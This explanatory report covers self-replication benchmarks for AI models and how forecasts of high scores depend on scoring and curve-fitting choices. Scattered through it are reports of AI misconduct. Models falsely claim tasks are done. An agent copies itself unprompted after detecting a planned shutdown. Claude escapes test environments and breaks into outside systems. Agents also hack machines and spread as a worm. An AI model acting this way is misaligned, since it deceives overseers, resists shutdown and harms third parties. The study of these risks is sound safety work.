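# Forecasting when AI models will reach high scores on self-replication benchmarks, and how the projection method changes the date

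## What is being forecast

An AI system replicates autonomously when it copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Researchers test for this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Forecasters fit a trend to the scores of successive AI models and extend it to estimate when a model will reach a high score, such as 90% or 95%. This is narrower than forecasting when AI will be able to copy itself. The estimated date depends on the scores and on several choices the forecaster makes.

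### Autonomous replication and the reasons for testing it

Copying a language model mostly means copying its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, along with the software that runs them. The largest models require moving hundreds of gigabytes, as experts pointed out in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and the receiving machine must be powerful enough to run the model. A system replicating on its own would therefore have to obtain computing power, by paying for it or by breaking in, install itself there and fix any problems.

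Definitions share that core but differ in what else they require. *RepliBench*, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) announced a benchmark of 86 tasks, describes copies that can go on to replicate across the internet. *SOCK* (2025), which presents another benchmark, requires both a working copy and replication that persists across different computers. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines self-replication as models creating copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". The report's scores do not measure this, because they come from tasks in which testers tell the model what to do and record whether it succeeds.

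People also disagree about what counts as a copy. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic described experiments in which agents spread across cheap internet-connected devices and pooled the devices' computing power to run a model. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, calls the label "self-replicating" "somewhat of a misnomer" for these experiments because they split a model over several machines, whereas a classic worm puts a full copy of itself on each one.

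Evaluators test for self-replication mainly because spreading copies are hard to stop. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the security lab Palisade Research, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, all treat self-replication as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. It argues that nobody can contain a self-replicating system at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. AISI says the harm could range from a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and wants early detection because the damage may be difficult to reverse.

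### The 2023 study

The idea took its present form in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the first public report from ARC Evals (now METR). The team used "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to mean a system's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new obstacles. They thought that measuring and forecasting ARA could inform decisions about security and monitoring, and that once a system had this ability, it would be much harder to put an upper bound on what else it could do.

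ARC Evals built four simple agents, one of them on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released, and tested them on 12 tasks in what it presented as a pilot study. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The team wrote that these tests could not rule out ARA in near-future agents, and that further training of the existing models might already produce much more competent agents. The results therefore did not set an upper limit on what the underlying models could do. The team suggested extrapolating from results on a larger set of tasks, which is roughly what forecasters now do.

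In a post called *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a researcher from the group then tried to define the threshold at which a system becomes dangerous. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and code, and some money. It meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, buy more computing power, install itself there and produce replicas with about the same starting resources, while being plausibly able to withstand attempts to shut it down. No laboratory can directly check whether a system would evade the police or accumulate billions of dollars, so the post sets an easier test. The system works under generally favourable conditions, and going from one copy to a few counts as evidence that it could go to many.

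Even that test is expensive and requires many judgement calls, so the post proposes lists of well-defined tasks as stand-ins. Some are tasks that nearly any replicating system could do, though completing all of them would be far from enough for replication. Others are harder, and a system might be able to replicate while failing a few. The author preferred stand-ins that were too easy to ones that were too hard, so that they would not overstate the difficulty of replication. If they work as intended, models should score high on them before they can replicate.

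The post also suggested that a developer could commit to never training a model that passes some fraction of the harder tasks, such as 50%. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy likewise defined early signs of self-replication ability as 50% aggregate success on a list of autonomy tasks. By February 2026 Anthropic had moved to a third version of its policy. The 2023 wording was weak because it defined the ability by the test result, so a capable model could count as safe if it was tested with little effort.

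### Agents, attempts and scores

A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools such as a command line or a browser, a memory, and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can work through a task in many steps. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, even when a chart shows only the model's name.

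Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through better scaffolds, more attempts, more computing time or extra training. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further, does not give them as much computing time as it could, and does not always build a special scaffold. Models can also fail for reasons other than inability. In AISI's replication tests, some models refused a task after noticing that the environment was simulated, and others reported a task as done without taking any action.

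Then there is the matter of how to count. The plain measure is the success rate: run a task ten times, and three successes give 0.3. Averaging over all tasks gives the benchmark score. The alternative is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so pass@10 is about 89%. A pass@10 of 90% requires only about a 21% chance per attempt.

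The formula holds for a single task but can mislead when applied to an average. An agent that always succeeds on one task in five and never on the rest also has an average success rate of 20%, but its pass@10 is still 20% because extra attempts don't help. Most real agents fall somewhere between these cases. AISI reported its original RepliBench results as pass@10 and the later ones, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as average success rates, so the two sets of numbers do not belong on one trend line.

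Pass@k is the more relevant measure when an agent can retry easily without being noticed, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant when one failed attempt would alert a defender.

### Four dates

Someone who asks when AI will be able to replicate may have any of four events in mind.

**A released model passes a given score.** This event is the easiest to check, because outsiders can run the test. AISI's charts date each model by its first release, even in some cases where AISI tested a later version.

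**An internal model passes that score.** A laboratory has a model before releasing it, so this event cannot come later than a public model passing it, and may come months earlier. Outsiders sometimes get access before release, as ARC Evals did with GPT-4 in 2023 and AISI has with some models.

**Some model could replicate outside a test.** The agent would then face real defences and have to find its own targets and resources. Palisade's experiments come closer to this than most, because agents had to break into a computer and set up a working replica there. The best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. But The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* notes that the target machines had weak defences and that the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Also, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that reached 81%, has no access to its own weights and installed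 a different model's instead.

Anthropic's projection of October 2026 is also about this event. The company projects that small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could gain the ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The evidence again came from a laboratory. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that only stronger models replicated fully, in simplified tests with some security measures removed. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Engadget that he would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried. Bailey expects self-replicating models, but considers it an open question whether they will take the form Anthropic describes.

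**A model does replicate outside a test.** Besides the ability to replicate, this requires a person to set the process off or a model to start it unprompted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that earlier studies mostly asked whether agents can replicate when told to, which leaves the unprompted case open. In December 2025 AISI had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. A first replication might also go unnoticed for a while, as a different kind of incident might have. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had got out of test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*, those break-ins might have stayed unnoticed if OpenAI had not announced a similar incident less than two weeks before.

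A projection from the benchmark scores of released models estimates only when a released model will reach a given score. If the projection is right and the laboratory tests its internal model with equal effort, the internal model will reach that score no later than the projected date. The projection gives neither an earliest nor a latest date for replication outside a test. Benchmark tasks are simplified, which suggests that the real ability comes later than the high score. But it could come before a score of 95% if the benchmark includes tasks that replication doesn't require.

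### From scores to a date

Every projection of this kind goes through the same steps, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

1. Choose the scores: which tasks, which level of elicitation, and success rate or pass@k.
2. Choose the models: all those tested, for example, or only record models, which scored higher than every model released before them.
3. Choose the curve, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top, and fit it to the scores by release date.
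4. Choose the threshold.
5. Extend the curve until it reaches the threshold, and read off the crossing date.

A hypothetical benchmark shows how much this can matter. Suppose the highest average success rate of any model was 20% in January 2024 and 60% in January 2026. A straight line through these two points rises 20 percentage points a year, reaching 90% in July 2027 and 95% in October 2027.

If the same models are scored on the same tasks by pass@10, and all tasks are equally hard for the agent, the January 2024 model already scores 89% and the same underlying trend crosses 90% within two weeks. The change in scoring alone moves the crossing date three and a half years earlier. The shift would be smaller in practice, because real tasks differ in difficulty and repeated attempts help less. Even so, a forecast of "90%" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies what the percentage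 measures.

The last step also assumes that progress will continue along the fitted curve, whichever scores are used. Recent results on related tests give some reason to doubt this, and mostly point to earlier dates. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), says that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". AISI tells readers of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* not to treat it as a forecast, so the dates people derive from its charts are not AISI's forecasts.

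## What self-replication benchmarks measure, and the scores so far

AISI's replication scores come from RepliBench, which tests the component tasks of replication separately. Other researchers have run end-to-end tests, in which an agent has to complete the whole sequence. Success rates in these tests range from 0% to 90% and depend at least as much on the test as on the model. In 2024, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) copied itself in nine of ten trials. In a harder test in 2026, the much stronger GPT-5 refused in 3 of 50 runs and failed in the other 47.

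### How RepliBench divides up replication

AISI chose its tasks by adapting fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the events that would have to happen first. AISI treated an AI system replicating on its own in the real world as the failure, identified four abilities the system would need, and broke each one down into tasks specific enough to test.

| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example of a task family |
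|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of the environment that holds them | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new machines | Put working copies on a network of machines |
| Persistence | Keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification |

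The benchmark has 20 task families, each with variants of different difficulty. For example, the tasks about moving weights vary in how strong the security measures are. AISI's announcement gives the total as 86 tasks in one place and 65 in another.

The agents work in sealed-off test environments. Where it can, AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. An agent opening a cloud account, for instance, has to handle simulated verification emails and text messages. The task family closest to full replication is Recursive Replication, in which the agent has to put copies of itself on a network of machines and AISI checks whether a copy can then do the same task. Even in this family, the agent doesn't have to earn the money for the machines.

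The design is better suited to showing that a model can't replicate than to showing that it can. AISI reasons that a model that fails any of these tasks probably can't replicate, at least by the route AISI has in mind. It doesn't claim that a model that can do every task separately could also carry out the whole sequence.

An average score can hide bottlenecks. Suppose a model always succeeds in two domains and succeeds 20% of the time in the other two. With each domain weighted equally, it averages 60%, the same as a model that succeeds 60% of the time in all four. Only the first model has serious bottlenecks, but both would appear at the same point on a trend line.

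### What the models scored

AISI published its first results, for seven models, in April 2025. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest variants.

By the pass@k formula, an agent that succeeds on only about 7% of single attempts at a task has an even chance of at least one success in ten. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have reached the 50% mark in some of the 15 families while failing most of its attempts. The result shows that the model could sometimes do these tasks, but gives little information about how reliably it did them.

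Models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as finding and renting suitable machines on a cloud provider's website. They also handled cryptocurrency transactions well. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at an identity check like those financial companies use. They struggled to set up lasting installations of an agent from scratch and to get model weights past the more realistic security measures. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially with later models, because the relevant AI tools had advanced since it ran the tests.

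Some failures had little to do with ability. Apart from the refusals and false reports of success mentioned earlier, AISI saw models skip important subtasks that seemed ethically dubious, submit incomplete solutions, and end their runs early despite instructions not to. With the same underlying skills, a later model would score higher if it followed instructions more faithfully and lower if it were trained to refuse more. Either change would bend a trend line fitted to the scores.

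TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmarks of dangerous abilities, lists an overall RepliBench score for each of the seven models that AISI tested:

| Model | First released | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 13% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 60% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 52% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 37% |
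| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 68% |

Five of these models set a record when they came out, but OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The record rose by 22 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, by 10 points in the next five weeks, and then by 8 points in eight months. With so few models, one release can make progress look fast or slow, depending on the forecaster's start date.

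A second series in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts much lower and covers 11 of the 20 evaluations, drawn from all four domains. AISI reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these evaluations, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These are average success rates, not pass@10. AISI doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't match the points on the chart to particular releases.

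GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so it was very probably the early-2023 model that scored under 5%. TakeOverBench lists it at 28%. Both scores could be right. TakeOverBench labels its scores only as a "performance metric", but if they are pass@10 scores, 28% corresponds to a success rate of about 3% per attempt on tasks of equal difficulty. The different selection of tasks may also explain part of the gap. Combining GPT-4's 28% from TakeOverBench with the 60% from summer 2025 in the other series would give a rise of 32 points in a little over two years, while the other series alone shows a rise of more than 55 points over the same period.

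Models have the same weaknesses in the second series as in the first. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on the early stages of replication, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without being noticed. These weaknesses, and AISI's warning that its report is not a forecast, are reasons to be careful about extending the trend. If models have little left to gain on the early-stage tasks, most of the remaining rise to 90% has to come from tasks on which they have made less progress, and the past rate of improvement may be a poor guide to how quickly that will happen.

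As of December 2026, the latest public RepliBench results are AISI's from the third quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, TakeOverBench showed 13 months without an update. AISI may well have tested newer models without publishing the scores.

AI companies now have less reason to publish their own replication results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts that Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter level of safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so whether it can release a model no longer depends on the results.

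The other published benchmark, *SOCK*, has five tasks that the agent carries out with ordinary command-line tools, and it combines the results into its own score. Researchers would have to run the same models on both benchmarks before adding that score to the RepliBench series.

Anyone projecting from RepliBench at the end of 2026 therefore has to start from models more than a year old. The only public evidence on how well newer models replicate comes from end-to-end tests.

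### The Fudan experiments

In a component test, the tester can give the agent everything it needs at the start of each task. An end-to-end test starts each stage from whatever the agent achieved in the previous one, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them.

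Even so, one of the earliest tests produced one of the highest success rates on record. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Over ten trials, Llama produced a working copy 50% of the time and Qwen 90%, according to SoylentNews.

The agents got command-line access and a short instruction to replicate. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, a Czech news article, explains that they had to work out which files they consisted of, then copy and adapt those files so that a new instance would run on the same computer or a connected one. The researchers used OpenAI's criteria for judging replication, but gave the agents somewhat more of a strategy to start with. In one failure, an agent tried to fix a problem by restarting and switched itself off.

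Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the Fudan work to 32 open-weight models, with ten trials each. The agent had to create a separate running copy of itself in a container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like another computer. A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent software were running there and the copy answered the tester's greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

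The researchers gave the agents considerable help. They supplied the login details for obtaining the new container, which came with a suitable processor and basic software. Each agent's own files, including its weights and startup scripts, were in one folder that it could read. No agent had to break into anything or pay for anything. However, the agents had no step-by-step instructions, and the researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of what to install. The test mainly measured whether an agent could work out how its own software fitted together and get it running elsewhere, within 40 minutes for the smaller models and two hours for the larger ones.

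Those are system administration skills, and models with more general ability tended to succeed at them more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, so LiveBench scores account for a little under half of the variation in success rates. No model that scored 39 or below on LiveBench replicated. Within the same family, newer and larger models usually got further, although Qwen2.5 32B needed fewer steps than the 72B version.

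Pan and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models, such as o1 and Gemini 1.0, and found that they could do only a few of the key subtasks. Pan and colleagues suspect the companies didn't get the best performance out of their models. That is plausible, because the Fudan scaffold made the model review its situation and plan three moves ahead at each step. But the companies had also set different tasks. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and DeepMind's included starting a machine on Google's cloud, while the Fudan agents only had to log in to a local imitation of a cloud service with login details they already had. So comparing the results doesn't show how much of the difference came from elicitation.

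The small number of trials also makes the scores imprecise. Seven successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the true success rate. Qwen2.5 72B scored 90% in the first study and at most 70% in the second, where no model scored higher. Chance or the changes in the task could easily explain the drop, but a forecaster who treated the two scores as a trend would conclude that the model had become worse.

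The team also tried harder settings, including target machines with missing software or too little disk space, and saw some successes. In another scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. Pan and colleagues describe these as successful cases. They are evidence that such behaviour can occur in a scenario built to elicit it, but not of how often it would occur elsewhere.

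### Breaking in first

Palisade's May 2026 study added the step that Fudan had left out, breaking into the target machine. The study divided the task into eight milestones, from finding the target to getting a reply from the finished copy, and counted a run as successful only if it reached the last one.

They gave the agent a prompt that named the target and set out the main stages, along with standard tools and all the files that it would have to copy. The target had one known type of security flaw, of low difficulty, and no further defences. The agent had to find the flaw and a way to use it without help. Across the whole project the team ran over 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the prompt, the type of flaw and the scaffold. The following results are for one target:

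| Model | Weights it installed | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
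| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their companies' servers, so those agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it could break into a weakly defended machine and set up a large model there, not whether it could get its own weights away from Anthropic, which is a separate domain in RepliBench.

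In this setup, when Opus 4.6 starts a chain of copies, Qwen agents continue it, and they succeeded much less often. The Qwen models copied themselves in full, so their lower rates are the ones that describe self-replication in the strict sense. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate equals GPT-5.4's. However, Palisade used different scaffolds for the two models and had the Qwen agents hand the copying over to a second agent, so the equal rates don't show that the models are equally capable.

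Refusals matter more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Leaving those runs out makes sense when measuring what a model is able to do, since someone might find a way around the refusals. The last column is a better guide to what happens when a person simply asks.

Palisade tested three successive releases from each of two companies on the same task, which makes its results the closest thing to an end-to-end trend line. Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% over nine months of release dates, with most of the gain in the last three months. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 65% to 90%, so the sample is big enough to show that the jump is real. However, that trend rests on only three points, all from one company. The GPT models scored 0%, 0% and 33%.

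Gradual gains in skill can produce a sudden jump like this. If a task has eight steps that all have to work, an agent that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about 6% of the time. At 97% per step, it succeeds about 78% of the time. This is only a rough model of what happened, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often go back and correct a mistake. But it shows how the same progress can look gradual on component tasks and abrupt in an end-to-end test. A success rate near zero on an end-to-end test is therefore weak evidence that success is far off.

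Installing the copy was often harder than breaking in. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs, and most of its failures came afterwards, when the second agent often could not find the model's files. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control in 36% and never produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer model of the same size, gained control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. Models tested on RepliBench also had trouble installing themselves on new machines.

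Palisade then tested whether copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The researchers had rented the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target. A chain of three copies is therefore possible under those conditions, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

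### A worm on a test network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a larger, isolated network of 33 machines and let an agent choose its own targets. The network included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, with security flaws common in company networks. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It started from one machine and ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated the experiment 15 times.

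On average, the worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of all 33). The copying continued for about five generations on average, and seven at most. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

This 62% is not comparable with Palisade's 81%, which is the share of runs that succeeded against one target. Guan and colleagues measured the share of a network that the worm had reached after a week. During that week the worm could fail on a machine, revise its approach and try again, so their number is more like pass@k than a single-attempt rate.

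The worm installed the model on captured machines that had a graphics processor. On machines without one, it installed only the agent software, which sent its requests to a model running on another captured machine. The 20.4 machines therefore include some that could not have kept working without another machine, and the count would be lower if a copy had to have its own model weights to qualify.

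The agent got most of its help from a scaffold that the team built for this purpose. The scaffold divided an attack into phases, consulted the model several times from different angles before each decision, kept a memory of what the worm had discovered, and supplied technical guidance when the model needed it. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations, including RepliBench, underrated small models because those models lacked knowledge more than reasoning ability. If so, a model can score well below what it would achieve in a specialised scaffold when it is tested in a general-purpose one. However, the experiments can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and people designed the scaffold. The experiments also tested only one system at one time, so they don't provide a trend to extrapolate.

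Because the worm ran on captured machines, it also did not need to earn money, rent computing power or prove an identity, all of which RepliBench tests. A model that failed RepliBench's identity check every time could still have spread this way, so poor results on one family of tasks can lower the average score without preventing this form of replication.

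## Straight line or S-curve: how the choice of curve moves the date

Few RepliBench scores are public, so a spreadsheet is enough to project them. The example below uses the five record-setting models from AISI's first tests. Their scores come from TakeOverBench, which is run by the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI. TakeOverBench cites the RepliBench paper but doesn't explain how it averages the task scores into one percentage, so "90%" here means 90% on TakeOverBench's measure.

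### Three curves through five scores

Least squares picks the curve that makes the squared gaps between curve and scores as small as possible in total. Let t be the number of years since GPT-3.5's release on 28 November 2022. The best straight line through the five records is

score = 17.24 + 23.93t

The record score therefore rises by about 24 percentage points a year. The line reaches 90 at t = (90 − 17.24) / 23.93 = 3.04, which is 12 December 2025.

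For an S-curve, the forecaster first converts each success rate p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. The scale has no upper end, because 100% would be infinite. A straight line through the log-odds turns into a logistic curve when converted back to percentages. For the same five models it is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.577 + 1.117t

The log-odds of 90% are ln 9 = 2.197, so t = (2.197 + 1.577) / 1.117 = 3.38, which is 15 April 2026.

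There are other S-curves. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared the line and the logistic with a Gompertz curve, which climbs early and then approaches its ceiling more slowly than a logistic does. It becomes a straight line on the scale −ln(−ln p), and the RepliBench records give

−ln(−ln p) = −0.583 + 0.712t

The three curves are almost indistinguishable where there are scores to compare them with:

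| Record model | Released | t | Score | Log-odds | Line | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28 Nov 2022 | 0 | 13% | −1.90 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0.29 | 28% | −0.94 | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1.46 | 50% | 0 | 52% | 51% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 1.56 | 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 2.24 | 68% | 0.75 | 71% | 72% | 70% |

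Their typical miss (the root mean square) is 3.9 points for the line, 4.5 for the logistic and 3.7 for the Gompertz curve. With five scores, those differences mean very little. The crossing dates are another matter:

| Curve | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | December 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Logistic | April 2026 | December 2026 | June 2028 |
| Gompertz | November 2026 | November 2027 | March 2030 |

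The choice of curve moves the 90% date by eleven months and the 99% date by almost four years.

Fitting the logistic to the percentages instead of the log-odds also moves the 90% and 95% dates about a month later and the 99% date about two months later. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so GPT-3.5's low score has more influence on the slope in the log-odds fit.

According to its *Benchmarks* page, TakeOverBench makes its own projections by fitting logistic curves to the record scores and starting each projection from the latest record model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68%, four points below the earlier logistic curve. Shifting that curve to pass through 68% without changing its slope moves the 90% date from April to June 2026, and the 95% date from December 2026 to February 2027.

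### Why the dates spread apart near the top

The line adds the same 24 points every year. A logistic curve has a speed that depends on where it is:

rate of increase = 1.117 × p × (1 − p) per year

The S-curve rises 28 percentage points a year when the score is 50%, slightly faster than the straight line. It slows to 10 points a year at 90%, about 5 at 95%, and about 1 at 99%.

On a logistic curve, the odds of success grow at a constant rate. On this fit, they roughly triple each year. A 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1, so going from 90% to 99% requires the odds to grow elevenfold, which takes more than two years. Near the top of the curve, the failure rate halves about every seven and a half months. Going from 90% to 98.8% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%.

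The threshold therefore affects the projected date far more on an S-curve than on a straight line. Raising it from 90% to 95% delays the date by two and a half months on the line, eight months on the logistic curve and a year on the Gompertz curve.

Measurement errors also shift the date more at high scores. On the logistic, going from 49% to 51% takes less than a month, while going from 94% to 96% takes four and a half months. Each gap is about two tasks out of 86. METR has had a similar problem with its measure of how long a software task AI agents can complete. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that as models approach the limit of its task suite, the results depend more on how the analyst processes them. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

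A straight line must also fail eventually, because no model can complete more than 100% of the tasks. This one reaches 100% on 14 May 2026 and would put the record at 113% in early December 2026. It gives negative scores for models released before March 2022. A forecaster who cuts the line off at 100% is still assuming that models master the last and hardest tasks as quickly as the ones in the middle.

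All three of the line's dates have now passed. No public RepliBench score is recent enough to show whether any model met them.

### Ceilings below 100%

The S-curves above assume that a perfect score is possible, but it may not be. A task can be broken, its scoring can reject correct solutions, or models can refuse to do it. If all 86 tasks count equally, five impossible ones would limit the score to 94.2%, so models would never reach 95%, however capable they were. Nine would limit it to 89.5%, so models would never reach 90% either.

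A whole task family can have the same effect for a time. The models that AISI tested for its first results failed the identity check completely. If that family stays at zero and TakeOverBench's measure weights the 20 families equally, the average can't exceed 95%. AISI expected better tools to solve this, so the ceiling would be temporary, but it could still flatten a trend just below the threshold.

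To include a ceiling L in the logistic, the forecaster replaces ln(p/(1 − p)) with ln(p/(L − p)) and fits a straight line as before. With the same five scores:

| Ceiling | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | April 2026 | December 2026 | June 2028 |
| 98% | May 2026 | April 2027 | never |
| 95% | September 2026 | never | never |
| 92% | April 2027 | never | never |
| 90% or less | never | never | never |

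At the five release dates, the curves with ceilings of 92% and 100% are never more than one percentage point apart, but the curve with the lower ceiling reaches 90% a year later than the other. Forecasters can't determine the ceiling from the scores so far, so they have to base it on knowledge of the tasks.

Fitting the logistic curve to the percentages without fixing its ceiling in advance puts the ceiling at about 76% and lowers the typical miss to 3.7 points, as good as the Gompertz curve. This fit implies that no model will ever reach 90%, because about a quarter of the benchmark is permanently out of reach. Five scores are too few to establish that, especially since the fit has three adjustable numbers and places the ceiling only eight points above the latest record.

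Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why S-curve fits go wrong. The ceiling has hardly any influence on an S-curve until the curve starts to bend. Before then, growth depends almost entirely on the growth rate, so one can estimate the growth rate from early data but not the ceiling. They construct curves that are identical up to half the height of their ceilings and then level off at very different heights. In a simulated epidemic, their estimate of the turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point had passed.

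S-curves are easier to fit to benchmark scores than to epidemics, because scores can't exceed 100%. If the ceiling is exactly 100%, the logistic curve for RepliBench passed its midpoint in April 2024, and three of the five scores come after it. Those later scores make the fit more trustworthy, but only if the assumed ceiling is right.

Later results have already cast doubt on a more prominent free-ceiling fit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had stopped accelerating in June 2025. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, though they note that the two fits optimise different things. They presented this as a sign of how fragile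 exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* charts the next model released as a miss for their curve. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's chart still showed an exponential rise at its last point in May 2026.

Time horizons have no maximum, so their continued growth doesn't show that RepliBench scores can reach 100%. But the case illustrates how easily an S-curve can indicate a false slowdown when its ceiling is estimated from the data.

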